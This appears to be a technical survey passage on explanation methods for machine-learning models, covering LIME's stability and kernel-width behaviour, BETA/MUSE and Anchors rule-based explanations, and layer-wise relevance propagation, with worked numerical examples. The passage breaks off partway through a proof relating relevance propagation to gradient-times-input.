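The procedure first runs LIME on every input in a dataset, then gives each word an importance equal to the square root of the sum of its absolute weights over all the explanations. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them. Suppose there are four film reviews and every weight is 1. The explanations of reviews A and B both contain "boring" and "plot", C's contains only "boring", and D's contains only "music". The importance of "boring" is √3, or 1.73, that of "plot" is 1.41 and that of "music" is 1. A user with time for two explanations gets A first, since it covers 3.15. B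 and C would then add nothing, so the procedure picks D, which adds 1.

Finding the best possible set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Submodular pick repeatedly adds the explanation that raises coverage most, until it reaches the user's limit. Coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation never adds more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller set inside it. For such functions, a known theorem guarantees that this method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

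Submodular pick helped both simulated users and crowd workers more than a random choice of explanations did. The method does not carry over directly to images, because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, and Ribeiro and colleagues left that problem for later. Coverage is also calculated from LIME's explanations without checking them, so if LIME wrongly gives "bad" a weight of zero in many reviews, submodular pick will treat the word as unimportant.

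### Testing LIME on models people already understand

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives what LIME does when the black box is a linear model, since a method that fails on a simple model can hardly be trusted on a neural network. The analysis uses a simplified tabular version of LIME in which the data follow a bell curve and each sample's weight depends on its actual distance from the input. With enough samples, LIME gives each feature a weight equal to the model's slope for that feature multiplied by a factor. The feature weights are in this sense proportional to the gradient, and features that the model ignores get zero.

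However, the factor varies from feature to feature. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and included eight features that the model did not use. With a kernel width of 1, the weights of x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. With a width of 0.53, the weight of x₂ fell to zero while x₁ kept its influence, so a user would have concluded that the model ignored x₂.

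The cancellation happens because the surrogate is fitted only on whether a value lies in the same bin as the input's value. For a linear model, the factor is the weighted average of the feature inside that bin minus the weighted average outside it. A narrower kernel moves the centre of the weighted samples from the data's average towards the input. At one width, the centre lands in the middle of the bin and the two averages are equal. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the input's value is 0.5, and its bin runs from 0 to 0.67. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives a critical width of about 0.70, at which the feature gets a weight of zero however steep its slope.

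The released tabular software behaves differently, as the same researchers found when they analysed its default settings. For a linear model with many samples, the weight of a feature is

slope × (average value in the input's bin − mean of the averages in the other bins),

and the kernel width has no effect. But the number of bins can now cancel a feature. Take a feature whose values spread evenly from −10 to 10, and an input with the value 1. With four bins, the input's bin runs from 0 to 5 and has an average of 2.5, while the other three averages have a mean of −0.83. The weight is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the input's bin runs from −2 to 2, both terms are 0, and so is the weight. When Garreau and von Luxburg switched from four bins to five for a ten-feature linear model and an input near the middle of the data, all ten weights dropped almost to zero.

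The kernel width still matters for nonlinear models. In one such model of wine data, a feature's weight changed sign as the width varied. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths for tabular data and consider the default width satisfactory.

Mardaoui and Garreau studied LIME on linear text models that use TF-IDF values. A word's TF-IDF value rises with the number of times it appears in a document and falls with the number of other documents that contain it. For these models, LIME gives a word a weight of about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient in the model and its TF-IDF value. They derived this for an extremely wide kernel, but experiments with the default width agreed closely. If the model only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and all others 0. LIME thus does well on these simple models, but in another experiment the word "came" counted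 against the prediction at a kernel width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

Garreau and Mardaoui found that the kernel width again has no effect on the weights when LIME explains a linear model of images. A patch's weight is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the pixel's value and the replacement colour. By default, LIME replaces a patch with its average colour, so a patch of uniform colour gets a weight of zero. With black as the replacement, the same patch would get a nonzero weight unless it was already black.

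For a linear model, integrated gradients summed over each patch give the same formula if the replacement image is the baseline. To see how far this similarity extends to neural networks, Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five highest-scoring patches under each method, dividing the number of patches that both methods chose by the number that either chose. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large pretrained networks, where chance would give about 0.05. On large networks, then, the two methods often highlight different patches. LIME ran the model 1,000 times per image, while integrated gradients needed 20 gradient computations.

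Garreau and Mardaoui also examined a model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one patch, LIME gives that patch a weight of 1. With a wide kernel and black as the replacement colour, a shape spread over two patches gives each a weight of about 0.5, and a shape spread over three gives each about 0.25. LIME finds the right patches, but their weights shrink because the model outputs 1 only if all of them are present. In the three-patch case the intercept is −0.25, so the surrogate predicts 0.5 for the complete image instead of 1. It underestimates the output for the same reason as in the "not bad" example.

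### Different explanations for the same input

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a 500-tree random forest trained on breast cancer data, with 1,000 samples and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs. This contradicts Ribeiro and colleagues, who called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples little weight.

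Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much LIME's explanations vary between runs on the same input. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two indices. According to *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), the Variables Stability Index measures whether the runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index measures whether the selected features keep the same weights. *BayLIME* (2020), which introduces a Bayesian variant of LIME, uses Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1. Since W cannot detect changes in the weights that leave the ranking intact, the paper also measures how widely each feature's weight varies. It notes that querying the model less often is the best way to speed LIME up, but makes the runs disagree more.

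The easiest fix is to set the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) lists this as an option, along with sampling by a fixed rule. A fixed seed makes the software repeat the same explanation, but the user won't see that another seed might have produced a different one. The paper also notes another source of randomness in tables, where the software draws a bin and then a value within it.

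Another fix replaces the random samples with training cases, which an algorithm selects by grouping similar cases. *OptiLIME* (2020) notes that the resulting explanations are stable but may describe the model badly in regions with few training cases. An unusual applicant, who may most need an explanation, would fall into such a region.

Using more samples also makes LIME's weights more stable. Garreau and his co-authors proved that, for texts, images and tables, the weights approach fixed values as the number of samples grows. Their proofs give little practical guidance on how many samples are enough, because the number that guarantees a given accuracy for a text grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words in it.

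S-LIME, a method by Zhou and colleagues, compares the two strongest candidates each time the Lasso is about to add a feature. It tests whether a fresh set of samples would very probably put them in the same order. If not, it estimates how many samples it needs, generates them and starts again. The required number grows with the square of the shortfall, so if the gap between the candidates is half as large as it needs to be, 1,000 samples become 4,000. No number of samples would reliably rank two features that matter equally, so the user sets a maximum sample size. An explanation with room for only one of these features hides that they matter equally to the model.

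### Different explanations for similar inputs

Garreau and von Luxburg showed that tabular LIME's weights depend only on which bins the input's values fall into. Two inputs in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the black box treats them differently. LIME can also give very different explanations for nearly identical inputs if a bin boundary separates them, even with unlimited samples.

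In the four-bin example, the feature's weight jumps from 3.33 times its slope at a value of 0.1 to −3.33 times its slope at −0.1, just across the boundary. The linear model's output changes by only 0.2 times the slope, but the explanation changes from "this value raised the score" to "this value lowered the score." Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may explain the instability other researchers observed in 2018. Narrower bins reduce the jumps. The software can also work without bins, but the explanation then no longer gives a range.

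### Making the surrogate match the prediction

In the "not bad" example, the surrogate predicted 0.6 for a review that the model had scored at 0.8. *Explaining the Explainer* had proved that some error at the explained input is normal in the simplified tabular version of LIME. In September 2026, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran measured this error for neural networks on 16 tabular datasets. They explained ten predictions per dataset, using 5,000 samples and five nonzero weights for each, and put the models' outputs on a scale from −1 to +1.

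The output of LIME's surrogate differed from the model's in all 160 cases. Some gap is expected, because a least-squares fit doesn't generally pass exactly through any particular point, but many of the gaps were large. The average gap ranged from 0.026 on a dataset of medical charges to 0.783 on Nomao, a classification dataset with 149 yes-or-no features. In 7 of the 80 classification cases the gap exceeded 1, half the distance between the two classes, so a surrogate that falls short by that much predicts the opposite class from the model.

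Koriche and colleagues propose anchored explanations, which must reproduce the model's output exactly at the explained input. Their method looks for the linear surrogate with the smallest squared error on the samples, among those that meet this condition and have at most k nonzero weights. SHAP, a related method, also requires the match but normally gives every feature a weight. One version of their method searches for the exact optimum, and it succeeded on every dataset with up to 69 yes-or-no features but usually reached its two-minute time limit on the larger ones. A faster, approximate version adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, moves to the nearest set of weights that satisfies both conditions, and repeats. It took at most 0.14 seconds on a graphics processor, with almost the same error.

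The comparison with LIME depends on the measure. LIME sometimes had the smaller squared error over the samples, for example 0.094 against 0.104 on data from the COMPAS court score, which is unsurprising because it has one fewer condition to satisfy. Koriche and colleagues care more about what they call relevance error. Suppose an explanation attributes a loan approval to high income and low debts. If the model rejects 2% of the similar applicants who share both, the relevance error is 0.02. More generally, relevance error is how far the model's outputs differ from the output being explained, across all nearby inputs that get the same total from the surrogate as the explained input.

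LIME had a higher relevance error than the exact anchored method on 15 of 16 datasets and matched it on the other. LIME's error was typically 1.3 times as large, and on a credit-approval dataset it was 0.043, compared with 0.007 for the anchored method. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number of samples, anchored explanations from 100 samples had lower relevance error than LIME's from 100,000.

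These results favour anchoring, but they have limitations. Koriche and colleagues designed their method to keep relevance error low, so that measure is not a neutral way to compare the methods. The errors also varied widely among the ten predictions from each dataset. All the data were tables converted into yes-or-no features, so the results don't show how much anchoring would help with texts or photographs.

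Anchoring does not reveal interactions either. Applied to "not bad" with equal weights, it gives 0.43 for "not", 0.13 for "bad" and an intercept of 0.23. These add up to 0.8, apart from rounding, but they still conceal that "bad" on its own makes the review look worse. Koriche and colleagues suggest adding products of features in future work. For this review a single product would be enough:

0.5 − 0.1 × "not" − 0.4 × "bad" + 0.8 × ("not" and "bad" together)

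This matches the model on all four versions. The right pair is harder to find in a longer text, since a review with 35 distinct words contains 595 pairs. Anchors, a 2018 method by LIME's inventors that is unrelated to anchored surrogates, looks for a set of conditions under which the model's label very probably stays the same, such as the presence of both "not" and "bad". It assigns no weights. According to Koriche and colleagues, however, its search does not guarantee that the set will be short.

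## BETA: describing the whole model by rules for regions

BETA fits one two-level decision set to the whole black box, rather than a new linear model for each input. The outer conditions define regions, such as men under 50, and the inner if-then rules give the black box's label within each region.

### Reading off one patient's label

Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate the format with BETA's seven-rule description of a deep neural network that labels people as depressed or healthy.

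| Region | Inner condition | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 50 | Past depression, no insomnia, no melancholy | Healthy |
| Men under 50 | Past depression, insomnia, melancholy, tiredness | Depression |
| Women of 50 or over | Depression in the family, melancholy, tiredness, no insomnia | Depression |
| Women of 50 or over | No depression in the family, no insomnia, no melancholy, no tiredness | Healthy |
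| "Default" | Past depression, insomnia, no tiredness, no exercise | Depression |
| "Default" | No past depression, weight gain, tiredness, melancholy | Depression |
| "Default" | Depression in the family, insomnia, melancholy, tiredness | Depression |

Suppose a 40-year-old man has had depression before but has neither insomnia nor melancholy. A doctor first finds his region and then the inner rule that applies to him, which gives "healthy". The explanation consists of five facts: his sex, his age group, his past depression and the absence of each symptom. It doesn't show which mattered most.

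The three rules headed "Default" presumably apply to everyone outside the two named regions. BETA also has a separate default label for anyone who meets no rule, which is the label the network gave most often to the training cases that no rule covers. For example, a 40-year-old man who has never been depressed gets this label, because both rules for men under 50 require past depression.

Some people match more than one rule. A 60-year-old man with no past depression but with insomnia, melancholy, tiredness, weight gain and a family history of depression matches the last two. BETA then uses the rule that agrees with the network more often. Both rules give "depression" here, but if they gave different labels, his label would depend on this choice.

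BETA's label is only a prediction of the network's label. If the network had labelled the first man depressed, the rule would explain the opposite decision.

### What counts as a good set of rules

BETA scores a set of rules on a dataset that the black box has labelled. Lakkaraju and colleagues use eight measures to do this. A predicate is a single comparison, such as "age ≥ 50", and a condition is one or more predicates joined with "and".

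| Measure | What it counts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | For each rule, the cases that meet it but have a different label from the black box | Penalty |
| Rule overlap | For each pair of rules, the cases that meet both | Penalty |
| Cover | The cases that meet at least one rule | Reward |
| Predicates | The predicates in each rule, outer and inner, added over all rules | Penalty |
| Feature overlap | For each distinct outer condition and each rule's inner condition, the features that appear in both | Penalty |
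| Size | The rules | Limit |
| Width | The predicates in the longest outer or inner condition | Limit |
| Regions | The distinct outer conditions | Limit |

The set of seven depression rules has size 7 and width 4. If the "Default" heading counts as a region with no predicates of its own, there are 3 regions and 35 predicates. Feature overlap is zero because age and sex appear only in the outer conditions.

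BETA looks for the set of rules that maximises

λ₁(P − predicates) + λ₂(O − feature overlap) + λ₃(O′ − rule overlap) + λ₄ × cover + λ₅(F − disagreement),

subject to the three limits. The λs are weights that the user sets or tunes. P, O, O′ and F are constants, large enough to keep every term from becoming negative.

Suppose all the weights are 1 and a new six-predicate rule covers 100 people whom no other rule covers. If it agrees with the network on 90 of them and adds no feature overlap, the score rises by 100 − 10 − 6 = 84. If another rule already covered the same 100 people, the new rule would not increase cover. It would also add 200 to rule overlap, since the formula counts each pair of rules in both orders, and the score would fall by 216. If the rule covered 100 new people but agreed with the network on only 50, the score would still rise by 44, so at these weights BETA would accept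 a rule that is no better than a coin toss.

Disagreement does not count people who meet no rule, even if the default label is wrong for them. Without the reward for cover, BETA could avoid errors by writing no rules that cover difficult cases.

### Finding the rules

BETA takes its conditions from a list that Apriori, a standard data-mining algorithm, compiles in advance. Apriori finds the combinations of predicates that hold together in at least a chosen share of the data. It doesn't need to check every combination, because a combination can't be common if part of it is rare. Any outer condition on the list can be combined with any inner condition and any label, so a list of 1,000 conditions and two labels gives 2 million candidate rules.

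The algorithm starts with the single rule that scores highest. It then deletes a rule, or adds one while dropping up to three others, as long as each step raises the score by more than a tiny fixed proportion. When no such step remains, it sets the chosen rules aside and searches again among the remaining candidates. After four searches, it returns the highest-scoring set of rules it found.

In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) published a longer version of the method, with the same objective and search, under the name MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations). They allowed at most 20 rules, 5 regions and 7 predicates per condition, and required each combination to describe at least 1% of the records.

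Users can also choose the features that define the regions. A doctor who wants to know how the network treats smokers and people who don't exercise can restrict the outer conditions to smoking and exercise. The penalty on feature overlap then makes BETA less likely to repeat these features in the inner rules. In the BETA paper's user study, people answered questions about the network faster with these tailored rules.

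To test this option, Lakkaraju and colleagues picked the features at random 100 times. They compared MUSE with a simpler procedure that makes a region for every combination of the features' values and then learns separate rules for each region. At the same agreement with the black box, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules than the better of two versions of this procedure.

### Agreement with the neural network

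In the main test in 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues used BETA to explain a five-layer neural network that labelled about 33,000 people from their records on an online health portal. They measured fidelity as the share of people for whom the explanation and the network gave the same label. BETA reached about 85% with 5 regions, while LIME needed about 20 local explanations to match it. BETA also reached 85% with an average of 10 predicates per rule, while the other rule-based methods needed at least 20. Its rules covered 95–98% of people and overlapped by only 1–2%.

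At 85% fidelity, the rules give about 15 people in 100 a different label from the network's. How good 85% is remains hard to judge, because the paper doesn't report how many people the network labelled healthy. If the network labelled 80% of people healthy, a single rule that called everybody healthy would have 80% fidelity. The 2019 paper describes the same comparison on the same dataset, but gives about 80% instead of 85% at 10 predicates per rule. It also reports that an older method, interpretable decision sets, did as well as MUSE for a given number of rules, so the advantage of the two-level format was in shorter rules.

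The advantage over LIME did not reappear in a later experiment. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) gave MUSE as many regions as LIME had local explanations. For LIME, they applied the nearest local explanation to each case. They built the explanations on data from one US state, school district or county, then tested them on data from that place and from another. The table shows fidelity to a five-layer network, first in the original place and then in the new one.

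| Data | LIME | MUSE | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions | 79% → 64% | 75% → 59% | 82% → 77% |
| School records | 68% → 57% | 66% → 51% | 73% → 71% |
| Health records | 81% → 69% | 79% → 61% | 84% → 78% |

LIME did better than MUSE in all six comparisons, and MUSE's performance fell the most when the data changed. The researchers think this is because MUSE learns only from the existing records, while LIME also uses altered inputs. If two features always occur together in the records, a rule can name the wrong one and still match every label, but it can fail for people who have only one of the two. Their own method, ROPE (Robust Post hoc Explanations), penalises a rule if its label is wrong for slightly shifted copies of a case. The version in the table fits a separate set of rules to each cluster of similar cases.

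### Is the search guaranteed to come close to the best rules?

Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, but Lakkaraju and colleagues state that their search always achieves at least about one fifth of the best possible score. They rely on a theorem from *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints*, in which Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues (2009) proved that this kind of search achieves at least

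1/(k + 2 + 1/k + ε)

of the optimum under k limits, where ε can be as small as the user likes. For three limits this is 3/16, or about 19%. The theorem requires the score to be submodular, or to have diminishing returns, like coverage in LIME's submodular pick. It also requires each limit to be a matroid. BETA fails both requirements.

A limit is a matroid if it meets three conditions. It must allow the empty set, it must allow every subset of an allowed set, and whenever one allowed set is smaller than another, it must allow some member of the larger set to be added to the smaller one. A limit of at most 20 rules meets all three, and so does the limit on width, which only excludes some rules from the start.

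The limit on the number of regions does not guarantee that some rule from a larger allowed set can be added to a smaller one. Suppose the limit is two regions, each defined by an outer condition. One allowed set has two rules, one for people under 30 and one for people aged 30 to 49. Another has three rules, all for people aged 50 or over. Adding any rule from the second set to the first would create a third region.

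This can trap the search. Suppose the user allows one region and 20 rules, and gives weight only to cover. Four regions each contain one useful rule, which covers 11 people. A fifth region has 20 rules that each cover 10 people, with no overlap, so the best solution covers 200. The first search starts with a rule that covers 11. To move to the fifth region, it would have to exchange that rule for one that covers 10, so it stops. The other three searches do the same. The final result is 5.5% of the optimum, well below 19%.

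The score is not submodular either, because of the feature-overlap term. Suppose a set contains only the rule "if age is under 50: if the person smokes, then depression". Adding "if the person doesn't smoke: if the person doesn't exercise, then depression" raises the feature overlap by 1, because smoking now appears in an outer condition and in another rule's inner condition. If the set had already contained "if the person doesn't smoke: if the person exercises, then healthy" as well, that overlap would already have been counted, and the same addition would not raise it. The new rule is therefore worth more to the larger set, which submodularity doesn't allow. No two of these three rules cover the same person, so none of the other terms can make up for the difference, and the whole score is not submodular whenever feature overlap has any weight.

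The 2019 version fixes neither problem. In its appendix, Lakkaraju and colleagues check the matroid property for the number of rules but only assert it for the number of regions. Their proof for feature overlap assumes that a new rule adds at least as much overlap to a larger set as to a smaller one, which is false if the larger set already contains the rule's outer condition.

Even a valid guarantee would be weak evidence that the rules are good, because the score includes very large constants. With 1,000 candidate conditions, the constant O′ alone is a trillion times the number of people in the data, while cover can add at most one point per person. If all the weights are equal, an empty set of rules scores within about a trillionth of the optimum.

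Both faults are easy to avoid. The feature-overlap term would be submodular if BETA counted a feature only when it appeared in both halves of the same rule. The limit on regions would have no effect if the user supplied no more outer conditions than it allows. ROPE has no feature-overlap term, and its only limit is on the number of rules, which is a matroid constraint.

The researchers measured the agreement rates by comparing labels directly, so the rates don't depend on the guarantee. Without the guarantee, though, nobody knows how much better the best possible rules would have been.

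### Anchors: one rule for one decision

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) also explains models by if-then rules, but searches for a new rule for each decision. An anchor is a set of conditions, such as the presence of both "not" and "bad" in a film review, under which the model almost always gives the same label, whatever the input's other features.

An anchor's precision is the probability that an altered input meeting its conditions gets the same label as the original. For text, the method alters inputs by replacing the words outside the anchor with similar ones. It accepts an anchor only when the sampled inputs give 95% confidence that its precision is at least 95%. An anchor's coverage is the share of all altered inputs that meet its conditions.

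The search starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds them one at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most precise candidates, and it uses most of its samples on candidates that are hard to tell apart. From the rules that are precise enough, it returns the one with the highest coverage. For a model of loan defaults, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less, which led to the label "bad loan".

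Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on new cases from three tabular datasets, with three models for each. Average precision was between 93% and 100%, but average coverage was only 1% to 29%. BETA's depression rules covered nearly everybody but matched the network for only about 85% of people. The datasets differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but BETA clearly sacrifices some accuracy to describe the whole model, while an anchor is precise but leaves most cases unexplained.

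Anchors become long when a prediction is close to the boundary between two labels. In one example, a model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race and occupation. Such a rule applies to few other people and shows little except that the decision was close. Two anchors with different labels can also apply to the same case, although Ribeiro and colleagues expect this to be rare.

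A user can describe a whole model by collecting the anchors that together cover the most cases, but must decide in advance how many to keep. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) often found in *CFIRE* that some classes had no rule when this number was too low.

### Later rule-based methods

CFIRE builds global rules from local explanations. It first runs LIME, integrated gradients or another attribution method on many inputs and finds sets of features that are often important together. For each set, it draws the smallest boxes that enclose inputs with the same label and keep different labels apart. Finally, it selects a few boxes that together cover the inputs. The boxes never extend beyond the data, so they have no open-ended ranges such as "50 or over", unlike many of BETA's conditions. Müller and colleagues tested the method on 700 models, 50 for each of 14 datasets, because equally accurate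 models can reach the same prediction for different reasons. CFIRE found suitable rules for nearly all of them.

The surrogate in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) also consists of boxes, but these can't overlap, so it needs no tie-breaking. It has no default label either, so it must be updated when a new case falls outside every box.

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) adapts BETA's format to tell people how to reverse a decision. In its method, AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), the outer condition describes a group, and each inner rule pairs a person's present situation with the change that should help. AReS drops both overlap terms but keeps the limit on regions, which Rawal and Lakkaraju again call a matroid. On German credit data, the advice worked for 78% of the people turned down by a neural network, but for 40% of those turned down by a random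 forest.

AReS also shows how slow the search can become. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022) found in *Global Counterfactual Explanations* that it worked well only with a very low Apriori threshold, which produced an impractically large number of candidates. The search took 45 minutes on the German credit data and over 18 hours on a set of home-loan applications. They achieved the same accuracy in under 5 minutes by discarding weak candidates before the search.

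Most rules specify when a label applies, but not when it doesn't. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to every applicant who meets a certain rule, but also to 30% of the others. The rule is correct, yet an applicant who doesn't meet it may still be refused. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, score a region by multiplying the share of cases inside it that get the output in question by the share of cases outside it that don't. The loan rule would score 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. Their method uses gradients to adjust the region's boundaries and raise this score, so it needs a differentiable model, whereas BETA needs only the model's labels.

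Global rules still lack a guarantee in recent work. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) builds them from explanations of single predictions by a type of graph network. Each explanation comes with a proof that its conditions are sufficient for the prediction, but the proofs do not carry over to the global rules. The evidence for those rules, as for BETA's, is therefore their measured fidelity.

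## Layer-wise relevance propagation: dividing the score among the inputs

With layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Bach and colleagues wanted to write an image classifier's score f(x) as a sum of numbers, one for each of the V pixels:

f(x) ≈ R₁ + R₂ + … + R_V.

These numbers are called relevances. The classifier reports an object if its score is above zero, so a pixel with positive relevance is evidence for the object and one with negative relevance is evidence against it. If the classifier outputs a probability, 0.5 is subtracted first so that zero again marks the point of greatest uncertainty.

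### Conservation and messages

Many sets of numbers add up to the score, and some of them are useless. In the linear loan model, +2 for income, −1.5 for debts, −2 for missed payments and a constant of 0.5 gave a score of −1. Dividing the −1 in proportion to the size of each feature's term, ignoring its sign, would give income −0.36, debts −0.27 and missed payments −0.36, as if the applicant's income had counted against the application. Bach and colleagues use a division of this kind as a warning. For a linear model, they prefer to give each feature its own term plus an equal share of the constant, so income gets +2.17, debts −1.33 and missed payments −1.83.

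In a neural network, LRP starts with the score at the output neuron and works back towards the inputs one layer at a time. It splits each neuron's relevance into messages, one for every neuron that feeds into it. These messages must add up to the neuron's relevance, and each receiving neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it gets. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer and equals the score, a property called conservation. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out.

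Conservation does not determine the size of each message. Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms could satisfy, and they propose several rules for computing the messages.

### The basic rule and its repairs

When the network makes a prediction, neuron i contributes z_ij = x_i × w_ij to neuron j, where x_i is the activation of i and w_ij is the weight of the connection. Neuron j adds up its contributions and its bias b_j, a constant, to get z_j. It then applies its activation function, such as ReLU. The basic rule sends relevance back in proportion to the contributions:

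message from j to i = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j.

An input that supplied a third of the sum gets a third of the relevance. If a contribution has the opposite sign to the sum, its message has the opposite sign to R_j. The activation function does not appear in the formula, so the rule also works for functions that have no derivative. The activation function still affects the result indirectly, because it determines the activation of j and therefore how much relevance j receives from the layer above.

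The rule works poorly when large contributions nearly cancel, because the messages become much larger than the relevance they divide. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 has contributions of 5 and −4.9, so that z_j is 0.1. The messages are then 50 and −49, which still add up to 1.

The epsilon rule adds a small stabiliser ε to the denominator if z_j is positive and subtracts it if z_j is negative. With ε = 0.1, the messages shrink to 25 and −24.5. They add up to 0.5 because ε has absorbed the other half. A very large ε absorbs nearly all the relevance.

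The alpha-beta rule limits the messages without this loss by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

message from j to i = (α × z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ + β × z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) × R_j, with α + β = 1.

Here z_ij⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z_j⁺ is the sum of all the positive contributions, including the bias if it is positive. The terms with a superscript minus are defined the same way for negative contributions. With α = 2 and β = −1, the setting Bach and colleagues used for photographs, the messages in the example are 2 and −1.

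Later papers usually write this rule differently. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, put a minus sign in front of β and require α − β = 1, so the same setting becomes α = 2 and β = 1. Putting those values into the 2015 formula would triple the relevance at each neuron with contributions of both signs. Even the correct setting conserves relevance only at such neurons. If all the contributions are positive, no input receives the negative share, so the neuron passes on twice its relevance unless the software handles this case separately.

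Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives a rule that distributes relevance using only positive contributions. Bach and colleagues had left open whether sharing relevance in proportion to contributions could be justified mathematically. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* describes a justification for the positive-only rule, called deep Taylor decomposition, for ReLU networks whose biases are zero or negative. For example, a unit that computes relu(2x₁ − x₂) has an activation of 3 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Only x₁ contributes positively. Lowering x₁ by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5, brings the activation to zero, and multiplying that change by the slope of 2 gives 3. All the relevance therefore goes to x₁, as the positive-only rule requires. In a deep network the argument is approximate, because it relies on treating part of each neuron's relevance as constant.

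Deep Taylor decomposition covers only part of the alpha-beta family. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives the whole family for ReLU networks from a game in which two players trace paths from the output back to the inputs. The game leaves α and β as free settings, so the derivation provides no rule for choosing their values.

### What biases absorb

A bias has no input behind it, but under the basic rule it takes a share of the relevance like any other contribution. The neurons that feed into j together receive

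R_j × (1 − b_j / z_j),

and the bias absorbs the rest. This share can be much larger than the score itself. In the earlier loan example with one ReLU unit, the unit's sum was 3 for debts plus 2 for missed payments minus 4, or 1, and the score was 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. The basic rule gives the unit a relevance of −2 and the constant 1 in the output a relevance of +1. The unit's −2 then divides into −6 for debts, −4 for missed payments and +8 for its bias of −4. The two inputs have a total relevance of −10, for a score of −1.

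Some versions, including the one that *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) calls LRP0, leave the biases out of the denominators. The applicant's debts then get −0.6 and the missed payments −0.4, which add up exactly to the score. These values are a tenth as large as with the biases included, but their ratio is the same. Bach and colleagues also suggest that users can share the absorbed relevance among the inputs afterwards.

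Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that relevances add up to the score exactly only if every bias is zero. They recommend temporarily setting the biases to zero to check that an LRP program works. Papers often state conservation as an exact equation and mention biases only in a footnote.

### Two answers with the same total

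Conservation does not determine the explanation even in a network without biases. Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = relu(2x₁ − x₂), f = 2h₁ − h₂.

For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, both units have an activation of 3, and the score is 6 − 3 = 3.

Under the basic rule, h₁ gets a relevance of 6 and h₂ gets −3. The inputs contributed 2 and 1 to h₁, so the rule divides its 6 into 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They contributed 4 and −1 to h₂, so the rule divides its −3 into −4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. In total, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 3.

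The positive-only rule leaves out h₂ because it lowers the score. The whole relevance of 3 goes to h₁, which passes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The table also shows the alpha-beta rule with the 2015 setting, α = 2 and β = −1, except at h₁, which has no negative contributions and so divides its relevance in proportion to its inputs' contributions.

| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Total of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
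| Basic | 6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Positive-only | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta | 6 | −3 | −2 | 5 | 3 |

The three explanations all satisfy conservation but disagree about x₁, treating it as irrelevant, as the more important input, or as counting against the result. The basic rule gives x₁ a zero because its effects through the two units cancel. The network still depends on x₁, since the score would be 2 if x₁ were 0. The positive-only rule leaves out the fact that x₂ also raises the score by lowering h₂. Sarpong and Commey similarly note that LRP, integrated gradients and related methods preserve a total but distribute it differently.

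### Gradient times input

In this network, the slope of the score is 0 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. Multiplying each slope by its input's value gives 0 and 3, the same result as the basic rule. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just a Black Box* that the two methods give the same result in ReLU networks under certain conditions.

The proof works backwards through the layers. Suppose that every neuron j in some layer has a relevance equal to its activation times the slope of the score with respect to that activation, R_j = x_j × ∂f/∂x_j. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the slope is 1. The basic rule then gives a neuron i in the layer below

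R_i = Σ (x_i w_ij / z_j) × R_j = x_i × Σ w_ij × (x_j / z_j) × ∂f/∂x_j,

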